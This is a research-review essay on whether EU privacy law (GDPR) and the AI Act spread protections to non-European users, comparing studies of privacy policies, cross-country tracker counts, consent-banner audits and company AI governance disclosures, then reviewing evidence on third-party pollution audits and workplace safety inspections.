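A new privacy policy does not necessarily give users new rights. Pinterest showed everyone the same policy, which listed the rights to see, correct, delete and transfer personal data, but it granted them only to users in the European Economic Area (the EU and three of its neighbours). In April 2018 Airbnb told all its users that they could ask it to erase their data, but the following January it limited this to users "in certain jurisdictions". Amazon and WhatsApp left their American policies as they were and posted new ones on their European sites.

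Software that measures how much text has changed will miss a clause like Pinterest's, so human coders also read a random sample of 150 US policies and 96 European ones. They checked for nine GDPR requirements, seven on users' rights and two on the company's legal grounds for collecting data. For each, they recorded whether the company offered it to everyone, only to Europeans, or not at all.

| Policies in October 2018 | Average score out of 9 | Sites meeting more than half of the requirements |
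|---|---|---|
| European sites, for European users | 6.13 | 76% |
| US sites, for European users | 2.98 | 35% |
| US sites, for American users | 1.23 | 7% |

Of the 150 US sites, 52 promised Europeans most of what the GDPR requires, but only 10 promised Americans as much. At least 42 companies had therefore written protections for Europeans and withheld some of them from Americans. Americans still gained a little, since 44 sites offered them more in October than in April, while 10 offered them less.

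Frankenreiter states the result more strongly in the abstract, writing that most US services treat the two groups differently. In the hand-coded sample, 58 of 150 (39%) did so. "Most" is accurate only for the sites that had strengthened their policies. The other 92 include sites that promised everyone the same thing, often very little. They may also include sites that, like Amazon, kept their European terms in a separate document, because the coders read only the policy shown to Americans.

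### How three quarters of firms can share a policy

Marotta-Wurgler and Davis's *Filling the Void* (2024) seems to contradict this. They also coded privacy policies by hand, comparing those on firms' US and EU websites, and found that 75% of firms used the same policy on both. They conclude that the GDPR has influenced how firms treat people it does not cover.

Much of the apparent conflict comes from what each study counted. A firm like Pinterest uses the same policy in Europe and the US, so it counts as uniform when comparing documents but unequal when comparing users' rights to have their data deleted. All 58 sites that Frankenreiter found favouring Europeans did so in a policy they also showed to Americans. The same group of companies could therefore have a high rate of shared policies and a high rate of unequal rights. The 75% figure doesn't measure how many of the shared policies contain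 a clause favouring Europeans.

The samples also differ. Marotta-Wurgler and Davis compared firms that had websites for both markets, while Frankenreiter started with the sites most popular among Americans, some of which had few European customers and little reason to mention the GDPR. Narrowing the comparison to 67 services with separate American and European sites brings the two studies' results closer. New text still made up a noticeably larger share of the European policy than of the American one in 33 of those cases, or about half, whereas Marotta-Wurgler and Davis found different policies at a quarter of firms. Companies that already run a separate German site have an obvious place to put a separate German policy, which may explain some of the remaining difference.

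Timing may also matter. Frankenreiter's coders read policies from October 2018, less than five months after the GDPR took effect, and Airbnb changed its mind after that. Later policies are harder to interpret because California's privacy law took effect in 2020, so a company that lets Americans delete their data today may be following that law rather than the GDPR.

The 75% figure is good evidence that European documents spread. Frankenreiter's measure is more informative for the user, and it suggests that the rights spread much less.

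### What the studies say about cost

The two studies also disagree about why some firms treat everyone alike. The usual explanation is that running two systems costs more than extending the stricter one. Marotta-Wurgler and Davis find their results consistent with this, and they attribute the cost to having different parts of one firm follow different standards. They find no support for the idea that firms copy the GDPR into their American policies for fear of a penalty if a European somehow comes under those policies.

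Frankenreiter tested the cost explanation on the 70 US sites that had strengthened their policies for at least some users. If cost were the reason, sites with a larger share of European visitors should be more likely to give everyone the same rights, because they gain less from treating the rest differently. Small sites should also be more likely to do so, because a system for separating users costs about the same at any size and therefore costs a small site more per user.

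Neither prediction held. The share of European visitors made no detectable difference to whether a site treated everyone alike, and larger sites were more likely to do so. The statistical model put the chance at 24% for an online shop with 22 million monthly visits and 40% for a similar shop with 113 million. For a dating or adult site with 22 million monthly visits, it was 81%.

Dating sites have no obvious difficulty telling Germans from Americans, but their customers have unusually strong reasons to want privacy. Frankenreiter therefore suspects that customer demand matters more than cost. *Contracting for Personal Data*, an earlier study by the same two New York University professors, Davis and Marotta-Wurgler, fits this view. As Frankenreiter summarises it, privacy policies became more protective between 2014 and 2018, but overall compliance with the GDPR's terms stayed fairly low and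 varied between industries.

Very large companies may have had political reasons too. Frankenreiter points out in ProMarket, a publication on competition and regulation, that Facebook announced its worldwide policy during the Cambridge Analytica scandal, when it badly needed to reassure users and regulators.

The test's sample of seventy sites is small, and the estimate for dating and adult sites is probably based on only a few of them. The prediction about size also assumes that separating users is mostly a one-off expense. Separation might be harder for a large company whose advertising, security and product teams all use the same user data than for a small one, so the cost explanation could still fit the result for large sites.

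More importantly, the test concerns rights that a company can restrict by adding half a sentence. Siegmann and Anderljung's argument about early and late forks suggests that such rights would stay in Europe. Writing a second policy takes some effort, so many firms keep a single text. Each deletion request from an American costs money to answer, while limiting the right to Europeans costs almost nothing. On this reading, cost explains both the shared document and the unequal rights inside it. It doesn't explain why Google and Facebook announced stronger protections for everyone, and Frankenreiter's explanations seem more convincing in their case. Frankenreiter also accepts that changes to a website's structure may be harder to confine to one region, and that a study of policy texts will miss them.

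Marotta-Wurgler and Davis found that firms with a physical presence in the EU were more likely to carry GDPR terms into their American policies. The researchers suggest that compliance staff may pass norms and resources between a company's offices. For example, a privacy lawyer in Dublin can send a solution to a colleague in Chicago, who may adopt it simply because it is available. But firms with European offices may also differ in other ways, such as how much they depend on European customers.

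A company's reason for extending European rights to Americans affects how long Americans are likely to keep them. If separating users really is expensive, the rights will last as long as it stays expensive, but a company that extended them to improve its reputation can withdraw them once people lose interest.

### Companies that cite the AI Act

*Is the EU AI Act reviving the Brussels Effect?* (2026), an opinion article in The Brussels Times, says multinationals "more often than not" found it efficient to adopt GDPR-style standards across their operations, and predicts that the AI Act will have a similar effect. Frankenreiter's results cast doubt on the first claim, at least for websites. The evidence for the second comes from a dataset built by the Thomson Reuters Foundation, the charitable arm of the news and information company.

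Thomson Reuters Foundation and UNESCO's *Responsible AI in practice* (2026) covers 2,972 companies in 11 sectors. In choosing companies, the Foundation favoured large employers and industries where AI poses greater risks to workers, so the sample is not typical of all businesses. The report found that 13% of the companies publicly claim to follow a formal framework for governing AI, and that 53% of those name the EU AI Act. *How the EU AI Act is reshaping company rules*, by the Euronews journalist Hajdari, describes a further analysis of the same data, which found that 47% of the companies citing the Act are headquartered outside the EU.

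These percentages sound large, but each applies only to the group before it.

| Group | Share of the previous group | Approximate number of companies |
|---|---|---|
| All companies in the dataset | – | 2,972 |
| Claim to follow a formal AI framework | 13% | 386 |
| Cite the EU AI Act | 53% | 205 |
| Cite the Act and have headquarters outside the EU | 47% | 96 |

The finding that nearly half of the citers are outside the EU is therefore based on about 96 companies, or 3% of the sample. American companies make up 35% of those 96, or about 34 firms, and roughly 18 of the American firms are in information technology. The Foundation itself fairly describes the effect as "not yet broad-based".

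The 3% can be compared with the rate in the EU. About 109 of the companies that cite the Act have their headquarters there, and the dataset contains 676 companies from continental Europe, a few of them Swiss or Norwegian. So roughly one EU company in six cites the Act, compared with about one in 24 elsewhere. Even in the EU, most companies did not cite it, and many may have seen no reason to because the high-risk duties were not yet in force.

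Some of the 96 companies may have been legally required to follow the Act, which covers many firms based outside the EU. Hajdari states that these companies have no legal obligation to follow it, but a foreign headquarters does not establish that. The companies outside the EU that cite the Act are concentrated among those most likely to fall under it, such as American technology and healthcare companies with large European businesses and Asian suppliers to global technology firms. It is unknown how many of the 96 follow the Act voluntarily.

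A citation also doesn't show where a company applies the Act. A personnel software vendor that writes "we align with the EU AI Act" may mean its whole product or only the version it sells in Germany. Finding out would require comparing the vendor's terms and instructions for Ohio with those for Germany, the same kind of comparison that revealed Pinterest's clause.

### Board oversight and human review

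The same dataset records what companies disclose about how they manage AI, and the number disclosing falls steeply as the questions get closer to daily work.

| What companies publicly report | Share of all companies |
|---|---|
| An AI strategy or guidelines | 43.7% |
| Oversight of AI by the board or a committee | 40% |
| At least one type of AI impact assessment | 28% |
| A policy to ensure that a human oversees AI systems | 12.4% |
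| Measures to reduce bias | 9% |
| A human rights impact assessment | 7% |
| A way for employees to complain about AI | 2.3% |

Hajdari describes the 12.4% as companies that require a human to review individual AI decisions and reports that nearly half of them have not worked out how to do this. Thomson Reuters Foundation and UNESCO use the looser wording in the table. The difference matters for résumé screening, because a manager who looks at the tool's overall results every three months oversees the system, but an applicant the tool wrongly ranks last needs someone to look at her application.

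According to Hajdari, companies that cite the Act tend to score better on having a clear plan for AI, board oversight and some openness about their data, and citing companies based outside the EU do better on these points than those inside it. But fewer than one in four companies assess whether their AI could harm employees' rights, even among those most engaged with the Act.

The Act may not have caused the better scores. Nearly every item in the table is more common among large companies, whether or not they mention European law. For example, 50.8% of companies worth at least $50 billion report a body that oversees AI, compared with 30% of those worth under $2 billion. A foreign company that follows EU law closely enough to cite it is probably large, close to the technology industry and able to draw on many lawyers.

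Employers that use AI in personnel work show the same weakness. The Foundation found 447 companies that publicly acknowledge using such tools, and only 7.4% of them, about 33, report consulting their diversity and inclusion staff on AI projects. One would expect those staff to ask whether a screening tool treats men and women alike.

The 40% and 12.4% figures both come from company documents, so the gap between them does not show how far companies' actions fall short of their statements. For the lower figure, the Foundation had a language model search annual reports, websites and published policies, and told it to record a practice only where the company stated it explicitly. Analysts checked at least a tenth of the sample, and companies could correct or add to their entries. If a company said nothing, the Foundation classed it as having provided insufficient information.

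Annual reports routinely cover the board's work but seldom explain how a recruiter handles a ranked list, so some companies surely review AI decisions without reporting it. In the survey that the University of Washington mentioned, 80% of employers with AI hiring tools said they review the tools' decisions. The two figures cover different organisations and can't be compared directly, but the contrast suggests that companies leave much of their practice unpublished or overstate it in surveys, and probably both.

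### The same words with different conduct

Frankenreiter gives two reasons for trusting privacy policies as a guide to what companies do. First, a company that treats users worse than its policy promises risks legal action, in the United States as well as in Europe. Second, companies might treat users better than they promise, but the privacy professionals Frankenreiter interviewed informally thought this was marginal at best. All of them dismissed the idea that sites with special rights for Europeans would extend those rights to other users. The interviews don't show whether companies keep the promises they make.

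Comparing only what a company says in each country can miss differences in how it treats users. Facebook is one of the two best-known examples of a company extending GDPR protections worldwide. In April 2018 it announced that it would use facial recognition only for people who turned the feature on. Users in the EU did have to turn it on, but according to a later complaint by the US government, it was on by default for many users in the United States. The complaint, which also covered other conduct, ended in a $5 billion settlement.

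The same policy wording can also be enforced differently across countries. Shortly before the GDPR took effect, Facebook switched the provider of its service for users in Africa, Asia, Australia and the Middle East from its European subsidiary to its American company. Some commentators thought the main purpose was to keep those users' complaints away from European regulators. A user in Kenya could read much the same policy as a user in France but have no European authority to complain to.

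Even inside the EU, where regulators could act, companies often changed their privacy policies without changing their conduct. Degeling and colleagues checked websites as well as their policies, and found that nearly three quarters of the existing policies changed while the amount of tracking stayed about the same.

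## Measurements of websites under European privacy law

Outsiders can see much of a website's tracking by visiting it, without relying on the company's privacy policy. When someone opens a page, the browser contacts the website's own server and then, on the page's instructions, the servers of other companies that supply advertisements, visitor statistics, videos or social media buttons. Each of these companies receives at least the visitor's internet address. Many also store a *cookie*, a small file that lets them recognise the same browser on other sites. Researchers call companies that follow people from site to site *trackers*.

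To measure tracking, a researcher rents a server in a European country, such as Germany, so that visits to websites appear to come from there. A program on the server opens each page in an ordinary browser and records every outside address the browser contacts. The researcher compares these addresses with a public list of known trackers and counts the matches. Repeating the visits from California shows whether the same websites treat Americans differently.

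### The same websites seen from ten countries

*Global Web, Local Privacy?* (Yu, Yin and Zimmeck, 2026) reports visits in January 2025 to 525 globally popular websites from servers in ten countries. The browser stayed on each page for a minute without clicking anything. Comparisons between countries cover only the 420 sites that loaded in all ten.

The ePrivacy Directive, an older EU law that works alongside the GDPR, requires a site to obtain consent before it stores or reads non-essential cookies, so a European who ignores the consent banner has not agreed to tracking. California instead lets a site track visitors until they opt out.

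| Visitor's location | Average tracker connections per site |
|---|---|
| Germany | 4.2 |
| Spain | 5.3 |
| Brazil, Canada, India, Singapore, South Africa, South Korea (together) | about 9 |
| Australia | 11.2 |
| California | 11.7 |

The average was 4.8 for the two EU countries, 50.5% lower than the 9.7 for the other eight. Because the websites were the same everywhere, the gap can't come from Germans preferring more private sites. It could have causes other than the law, such as advertisers paying less to reach people in some countries, and Yu and colleagues accept that their method shows only a correlation.

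A smaller test supports the legal explanation. On 36 of the sites, the researchers compared tracker connections when a visitor accepted the banner and when the visitor ignored it. Ignoring it reduced connections by 48.5% in Germany but by only 21.1% in California. About half of the German tracking therefore began only after the visitor accepted, as one would expect under a law that requires consent first.

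The sites also differed in where they showed a banner at all.

| Where the site showed a banner | Number of sites | Share |
|---|---|---|
| All ten countries | 119 | 28% |
| Only Germany and Spain | 68 | 16% |
| Germany, Spain and one other country | 39 | 9% |
| Other combinations | 97 | 23% |
| Nowhere | 97 | 23% |

Yu and colleagues see a moderate Brussels Effect in the 28% of sites that showed banners everywhere. But they think EU law acts mainly as a "Brussels shield", which protects people inside the EU and does little for anyone else.

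The 28% figure probably overstates voluntary convergence. Privacy laws in the other eight countries generally require some notice too, so a company may show its banner in São Paulo because of Brazilian law. The researchers also counted any visible notice about data collection as a banner, even if it offered no way to refuse. On the other hand, many sites showed no banner in any country. Among the roughly 310 sites that showed one in Germany, 38% showed one in every country.

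A consent banner protects a visitor in California less than one in Germany, because most trackers in California load whether or not she responds. Companies have extended the notice to more places than the protection. Privacy policies followed the same pattern. Three quarters of firms used the same text on both sides of the Atlantic, but many reserved rights for Europeans.

Separating visitors by country also seems easy. In 990 of 4,200 visits, the page contacted a "geolocation" address belonging to OneTrust, a company that sells consent banners, which suggests that the banner software looks up where a visitor is. If so, a website can buy geofencing with its banner, and maintaining a second version costs almost nothing.

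Prasad, Vora and colleagues (2026), in *RegTrack*, found an even larger gap. They visited 743 popular sites from eight locations, including Ohio, and counted about 80% fewer tracking domains in the EU before consent. In Chrome, the average was 9.3 in France and 48.5 in Ohio. These numbers are higher than Yu and colleagues' partly because the two teams used different tracker lists, so only the ratios are comparable.

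Prasad and colleagues also had a program accept the banners. The average number of tracking domains per site rose to 33.9 in France and 56.2 in Ohio, so France's average was about 40% lower than Ohio's, compared with about 80% lower before. They cite user research in which 72% of people accepted everything. If that rate applied in both places, a typical visitor would encounter about 27 tracking domains per site in France and 54 in Ohio. On this rough calculation, the law halves tracking for actual Europeans, many of whom click "accept" to dismiss the banner.

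The visitor's location mattered much more than the website server's, which is further evidence of geofencing. A visitor in Ohio who switched from Chrome to Brave, a browser designed to block trackers, encountered 31% fewer tracking domains. This reduction was much smaller than the one she would get by appearing to be in France and ignoring the banners.

### Whether enforcement explains the gap

Seven of the ten countries in the study by Yu and colleagues legally require consent before tracking, but visitors in five of those seven (Brazil, India, Singapore, South Africa and South Korea) encountered far more trackers than visitors in Germany and Spain. Yu and colleagues conclude that a law needs active enforcement to work. The trade press made a stronger claim, as in Help Net Security's article *GDPR works, but only where someone enforces it*.

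The data cannot support that headline. The researchers rated enforcement as high only in Germany and Spain, which are also the only two countries in the data under EU law. Companies may instead be responding to something else the two countries share, such as the maximum fine of 4% of worldwide turnover, the EU court's ruling that a pre-ticked box is not consent, or the size of the European market.

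Enforcement had no apparent effect among the other eight countries. South Korea, which the researchers rated medium for enforcement, had roughly as much tracking on the global sites as the four countries rated low. California and Australia, also rated medium, had the most tracking of all. That may be because they let sites track by default, but even so, only the two EU countries support the claim.

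Better evidence would come from places where the law stays the same and enforcement varies. *Economic research on privacy regulation* (Johnson, 2023), a review of GDPR studies, mentions several that found effects varied between EU countries depending on how strict firms thought the national regulator was. The timing also fits the theory. According to Johnson, regulators repeatedly criticised websites and their technology suppliers but did not fine them until the end of 2020. Tracking recovered within months during those early years, whereas the large gap that Yu and colleagues measured dates from 2025.

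The timing is only suggestive, because the early and late studies visited different sites and counted different things. By 2019, before the fines, websites were already setting fewer cookies for Europeans than for Americans. Enforcement probably matters, but comparing ten countries is not enough to measure its effect.

European privacy law may make little difference for people outside Europe. EU regulators have issued 833 fines, worth about €3 billion, to organisations that lacked a legal basis for using personal data, but Californians still encounter more than twice as many trackers as Germans on the same websites. The theory predicts this for a protection that companies can easily switch off by country.

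### Websites that the GDPR does not cover

In an earlier study, *Regulatory Spillovers and Data Governance*, Peukert, Bechtold and colleagues (2022) followed 110,706 websites from May 2017 to November 2018. They found that even sites the GDPR did not cover reduced their contact with outside technology companies when the law took effect, which seems to contradict the idea of a shield.

They used an archive that records the outside domains each homepage contacts, roughly every two weeks. The number had been rising for years, so comparing averages before and after the law would have been misleading. They instead estimated the sudden change at the deadline, using a model that in simplified form is

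log(outside domains contacted + 1) = the site's usual level + time trend + jump on 25 May 2018

with separate trends before and after the jump. They then sorted the sites by the location of the owner and of the audience.

| Owner | Audience | Does the GDPR apply? | Jump in outside domains | Jump in domains that set cookies |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| EU | EU | Yes | −7.6% | −10.4% |
| EU | Elsewhere | Yes | −4.9% | −6.5% |
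| Elsewhere | EU | Yes | −4.5% | −7.0% |
| Elsewhere | Elsewhere | No | −2.2% | −3.1% |

The study in the bottom row provides the best direct evidence of a de facto Brussels Effect on conduct. It covers more than 68,000 websites, and its result held up fairly well in two checks. Online piracy sites, which have little reason to care about privacy law, showed no significant change. A second dataset, from real users' browsers in the US and the EU, led to the same basic conclusion.

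But the effect was small and brief. The average site in that group contacted about 15 outside domains, so a 2.2% cut amounts to one fewer domain for every three sites. By November 2018 these sites were contacting far more outside domains than just before the law took effect. Contacts that set cookies stayed down at the sites the GDPR covered but returned to their old level at the others. In October they fell again in all four groups, around the time that the Safari and Firefox browsers started blocking such cookies.

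Peukert and colleagues suggest that companies wanted to avoid running two versions of a site, expected similar laws at home, or hoped to attract European customers later. None explains well why the change faded, since two versions cost as much to run in November as in June. The researchers also point out that many foreign companies didn't know whether the GDPR applied to them. A temporary scare fits the timing better. Companies could have removed a few trackers in May as a precaution and relaxed when no fines arrived.

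### How both findings can be true

Peukert and colleagues measured a change over time. Seven years later, Yu and colleagues measured a difference between places. A hypothetical website shows how one company could produce both results.

| Date | Trackers for a visitor in California | Trackers for a visitor in Munich |
|---|---|---|
| April 2018 | 20 | 20 |
| June 2018 | 19 | 19 |
| January 2025 | 24 | 12 |

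In May 2018 the company's lawyers remove one tracker from the code that every visitor receives. Over the following years the marketing department adds five more, and the company installs a banner that blocks half of all the site's trackers for European visitors until they accept. A researcher who studied the site in 2018 would correctly report that the GDPR had reduced the number of trackers Californians met by 5%. By 2025, a researcher would correctly report that Europeans met half as many trackers as Californians, who now met more than they had before the GDPR took effect.

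The two teams also looked at different websites. In the 2018 data, the cuts came mostly from less popular sites. For the 599 sites that ranked in the world's top 1,000, the estimates for those outside the GDPR's reach are too imprecise to show any reduction. Yu and colleagues studied only very popular sites. A small publisher may delete a tracker it doesn't understand, while a large one has the staff and advertising income to make geofencing worthwhile.

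The archive that Peukert and colleagues used visits every site from California. If a company withheld trackers only from European visitors starting in May 2018, the archive would have shown no change. The main estimates therefore capture changes that reached Americans and may understate what Europeans gained. They are well suited to detecting spillovers, but they show very little spillover to sites the law did not cover.

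### Audits of consent banners

Even in Europe, cookie banners often fail to meet legal requirements. Nouwens and colleagues (2020) audited the five most popular banner products on the 10,000 most visited British websites. *Narrowing Data Protection's Enforcement Gap* (Lancieri, 2022) reports that only 11.8% of the sites met minimum legal requirements. Another audit, of 1,426 banners, found violations on 54% of sites. About 10% of sites stored cookies before the visitor made a choice, and 5% did so after the visitor refused.

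In *Cross-Jurisdictional Compliance with Privacy Laws*, Smeets, Campobasso and Zannone later audited 535 news, shopping and government websites against a much longer checklist of 25 requirements drawn from EU law and official guidance. When they visited from the EU, 97.8% of the sites broke at least one requirement.

The audit counts a site as a violator if it fails any one of 25 requirements, so its failure rate does not show that compliance has collapsed since 2020. Some requirements are central to privacy, such as storing no unnecessary cookies after a refusal. Others concern the expiry date of each cookie, how easy the text is to read, or whether the banner avoids the conditional tense. The failure rate also depends heavily on the number of requirements. For consent to be "specific", the audit set only two, and 51.6% of sites failed at least one of them.

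In their audit, Smeets and colleagues found that about 26% of sites used geofencing, which means they changed their privacy controls according to the visitor's location, for example by showing a banner only in some countries. The rate was 45% for American sites and 11% for EU sites. It was 43% for news sites, which often depend on advertising, and 7.5% for government sites. The many government and local sites in the sample may explain why the overall rate was lower than in the study by Yu and colleagues, where nearly half of the global sites showed a banner in some countries but not others.

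Sites that varied their controls by location tended to violate EU and British rules somewhat more often than sites that treated everyone alike, even after the researchers accounted for a site's country and type. However, the sites that varied their controls complied better with California's rules. Uniformity may not have caused the better compliance in Europe, since a company that takes European rules seriously might both follow them more carefully and be more willing to extend them to users elsewhere.

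### Why reviewers disagree about the GDPR

Lancieri reviewed 26 studies of the GDPR and California's privacy law and reports that none found a meaningful improvement in people's privacy. Yet economists have published studies in which companies clearly changed their practices. Much of the disagreement comes from treating compliance with the law as the same thing as an improvement in privacy.

In a 2021 draft covering 22 of the studies, Lancieri wrote that none had found meaningful legal compliance. The published abstract says that none found a meaningful improvement in privacy, which is a different claim and needs different evidence. Several of the studies checked websites only once. An audit done only in September 2019, for example, can show that most websites break the law, but not whether they behaved better or worse in 2017.

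Other papers on the draft list have little bearing on either question. One found that the GDPR had no effect on agreements between internet service providers. Another is a legal analysis of what valid consent requires. Two counted how many American companies let Californians request their data and how many Californians made such requests.

The list also includes results that some readers would call improvements. One study of 5,100 websites linked the GDPR to a 9% drop in tracking cookies at the typical site, and another found that popular Android apps asked for fewer permissions. The draft gives a 12% fall in tracking cookies for the study by Peukert and colleagues, although no group in the published version fell by more than 10.4%. Lancieri considers such effects limited, which is a reasonable judgment about their size. But "no meaningful improvement" is Lancieri's assessment of 26 mixed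 results and does not mean that all 26 showed no effect.

The economic studies mostly start from a comparison over time, so they are better placed to detect change. Johnson, Shriver and Goldberg tracked about 27,000 popular websites in the EU, the US and Canada. By Lancieri's account, their use of outside technology companies fell by 14.9% when the GDPR took effect and returned to its earlier level by the end of 2018. Johnson, one of the three, lists the work of Lukic, Miller and Skiera on trackers among several studies with the same pattern of a fall followed by a recovery. (The summary is a little too gloomy about Peukert and colleagues, who found a more lasting reduction in cookies where the GDPR applied.)

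Tracking was growing anyway and might have grown further without the GDPR, so the recovery does not prove that the law stopped working. Johnson, Shriver and Goldberg argue that weak compliance, changing norms, a lack of enforcement and the industry's own growth all contributed to the recovery, so they put more trust in the immediate fall as evidence of the law's effect.

Data storage shows a different pattern. Demirer and colleagues used records from Microsoft's cloud computing service, which include activity that website visitors cannot observe. Johnson reports that in the GDPR's second year, European firms stored 26% less data and did 15% less computing than would be expected from the behaviour of American firms. The effect had grown since the first year. Demirer and colleagues estimate that the law acted like a 20% tax on the cost of storing data.

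This is probably the strongest evidence that the GDPR changed practice, because deleting data or not collecting it goes well beyond paperwork. Firms could have moved some data to other providers or to their own machines, which would make the true reduction smaller. The result is a difference between European and American firms, so it suggests both that the law worked in Europe and that American firms did not cut back as much. If both groups had reduced their data equally, the study would have shown no effect.

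Johnson describes the same difficulty for the whole field. Economists like to estimate a law's effect by comparing the companies it covers with companies it doesn't. If some of the uncovered companies follow the law anyway, the comparison understates its effect. The 2.2% in the bottom row of Peukert and colleagues' table therefore complicates estimates of the GDPR's effect in Europe, though not by much.

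Aridor, Che and Salz studied data from online travel sites and found that the number of cookies visible to an advertising intermediary fell by 12.5% after the GDPR, because some people refused consent. But the remaining visitors were easier to follow over time. Some privacy-minded people had previously deleted their cookies often, which made one person look like several. Once they could refuse outright, they disappeared from the data, which left a cleaner record of everyone else. Those who refused were better off, but the intermediary could probably predict the others' behaviour more accurately.

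### What a tracker count leaves out

Counting trackers gives each one equal weight, although one connection to Google can reveal more about a person than ten connections to small advertising firms. Peukert and colleagues found that Google lost some business after the GDPR, but that its share of all connections rose by about 0.3 percentage points, from just under 30%. Its share of the market for visitor statistics rose by 1.4 points. Fewer companies may now hold a larger share of the data about each visitor.

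Companies can also move tracking to places where an outside visitor can't see it. Lancieri notes that Google and Facebook responded to privacy laws by embedding their code in the websites' own software, where it no longer looks like contact with a third party. A website can also pass data to an advertiser directly from its own server. Other methods recognise a device by its combination of settings, without a cookie. If such methods spread most where the law is strictest, the measurements overstate Europe's advantage because they miss this tracking.

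Most studies measure only a site's homepage, even though one found that the average number of trackers rose from 20 to 34 when researchers visited four pages of a site. Few cover mobile apps. Visits from a server in a data centre also have no browsing history behind them, so advertisers may treat them differently from a real person's visits.

A tracker count can also overstate the harm, because a company that receives a connection may discard the data at once. The absence of a connection is more reliable evidence, because it means the browser sent that company nothing. Outside measurements cannot show whether a company deletes the data it receives or uses it only for the stated purpose, but the company's own staff can report this.

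### How far the results apply to AI

Tracking is among the areas where companies are least likely to apply the strictest rules everywhere. Off-the-shelf software lets a website block trackers by country, and the website earns less from every foreign visitor it chooses to protect. Johnson cites research suggesting that an advertisement sells for about twice as much when it comes with a cookie that identifies the visitor across sites.

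Human review in the résumé screening tool has both features, so the website studies are a fair guide to what will happen to that review. They suggest applicants in Ohio are more likely to see a notice about AI than to have a person read their application.

The same studies provide much less evidence about safety tests that lead a developer to retrain a general-purpose model, because a change to a shared model reaches users everywhere. The closest parallel in the website data is the deletion of trackers from companies' shared code in 2018, which also reached Californians, at least for a while.

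The GDPR applies to almost every organisation in Europe, and no regulator can inspect millions of websites. But only a handful of developers make the most capable AI models, so the AI Office can get to know each of them. Widespread violations by websites are therefore a poor guide to how those developers will behave. They may be a better guide to how vendors of hiring tools will behave, because there are many such vendors and many national authorities will supervise their tools.

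Researchers can use the same method to study the parts of an AI product that users can see. They can ask a chatbot the same questions from servers in Munich and Ohio and compare its notices and refusals. If they had customer access, they could also submit identical invented résumés to the German and American versions of a screening tool. But the method can't show whether a developer skipped a test before release. Finding that out takes inside access, a truthful report or a whistleblower.

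Peukert and colleagues thought that the draft AI Act, with its large fines and wide reach, could influence companies abroad as the GDPR had. A single measurement would probably be a bad way to find out, because in their data the reduction at websites outside the GDPR's reach was visible in June 2018 but gone by November. Researchers who compare the European and American versions of AI products will need to repeat the comparison well after each deadline.

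## Experiments and outcome studies on audits, inspections and certification

Counting a website's trackers shows what the site does, but not whether its visitors come to less harm. Research on pollution and workplace safety can measure outcomes, because laboratories can test waste water and insurers record injuries. Lawmakers took most of their tools for AI from fields like these, including outside audits, government inspections, written risk plans and certified management systems.

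### Who pays the auditor

Since 1996 the Indian state of Gujarat has required many of its more polluting factories to commission an environmental audit every year. The auditor visits three times, measures pollutants in the waste water and chimney gases, and reports to the state's pollution regulator. Auditors need technical qualifications, can't serve the same factory for more than three years in a row, and can lose their licence for a false report, but the factory chooses and pays its own auditor.

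In *Truth-Telling by Third-Party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms* (2013), Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues worked with the regulator to test a reformed audit system. They randomly assigned about half of 473 factories around two large cities to the new system for two years.

| | Ordinary audits | Reformed audits |
|---|---|---|
| Who chose the auditor | The factory | The researchers, at random |
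| Who paid | The factory, about 24,000 rupees | A central fund, 45,000 rupees on average |
| Repeat measurements by independent engineers | None expected | 20% of readings, unannounced |
| Bonus for accuracy | No | In the second year |
| Readings reported as within the legal limit | 83% | 68% |

A proper audit of a textile factory, the most common kind of factory in the study, cost about 40,000 rupees. The usual price was 24,000, so auditors who charged that were probably not taking all the samples.

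To check the auditors' honesty, the team sent engineers to factories in both groups soon after the audits to measure the same pollutants at the same places. Under the ordinary system, 29% of audit readings falsely showed a factory to be within the limit. The reform reduced these false passes by about 80%. Audit firms that worked under both systems at once reported more pollution at the factories where the reform applied, which makes it unlikely that the reform had simply attracted more honest auditors.

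About six months after the last audits, factories in the reformed group polluted less than those in the other group, by an average of 0.21 standard deviations. For a common measure of organic matter in waste water, that is a drop of about 43 milligrams per litre. The average reading was 191 and the legal limit was 30, so a factory could cut its pollution by that much and still be far over the limit. This helps explain why the share of readings within the limit rose only from 57% to 60%, a difference that could be due to chance.

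Nearly all the improvement came from the factories that polluted most. The regulator threatened to close a factory or cut off its electricity in more than 70% of cases where pollution exceeded ten times the limit, but in fewer than 10% of cases where it was just above the limit. Owners made few changes if they had little to fear from an honest report. In a companion experiment that the same team published in 2018, some factories received more than twice as many government inspections, but average pollution hardly changed because the regulator still reserved heavy penalties for extreme cases.

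The audit reform introduced its four parts together, so it is not possible to say how much each contributed. Two findings offer clues about their separate effects. Reported pollution jumped at the start of the second year, when the accuracy bonus began, and auditors who had recently had a reading checked also became more accurate at factories outside the reform. The estimated fall in pollution depends partly on a few very dirty factories, and capping the top 1% of readings reduces it from 0.21 to 0.11. Two years may also be too short for factories to find ways to corrupt the engineers.

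Even so, this is the best evidence on whether it matters who pays the auditor. Duflo and colleagues wrote that in every other audit market they knew of, the audited company hires the auditor.

### Inspecting the workplace or its paperwork

Government inspectors are not paid by the companies they inspect. From 1996 to 2006, California's workplace safety agency, Cal/OSHA, randomly chose some workplaces in dangerous industries for inspection. David Levine, Michael Toffel and Matthew Johnson compared 409 of the inspected firms with 409 similar firms. Levine's testimony to a congressional committee, *Randomized Government Safety Inspections Reduce Worker Injuries with No Detectable Job Loss* (2012), reported that the inspections reduced worker injuries with no detectable job loss.

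The injury counts came from insurance claims, because inspectors often make companies keep fuller safety logs, which can make injuries seem to rise. After an inspection, injuries fell by 9.4% and their cost fell by 26%. The improvement lasted at least five years, with no sign of harm to jobs, sales or the firms' survival.

The team did not have the list from which the agency had drawn the firms, so it had to pick the comparison firms itself. The study was therefore not quite a clinical trial, though Levine likened it to one, and the Department of Labor's review rates its causal evidence as moderate.

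Later research covers many more workplaces.

| Study | Comparison | Difference in injuries |
|---|---|---|
| Levine, Toffel and Johnson | 409 inspected firms and 409 similar ones in California | 9.4% fewer |
| Federal lottery, first analysis | 13,251 workplaces, chosen or not chosen for inspection | 3% fewer serious injuries over about four years |
| Federal lottery, published paper | Effect of each inspection | 9% fewer serious injuries over five years |
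| Review of European and North American studies | Inspected and uninspected workplaces | 25% lower risk |

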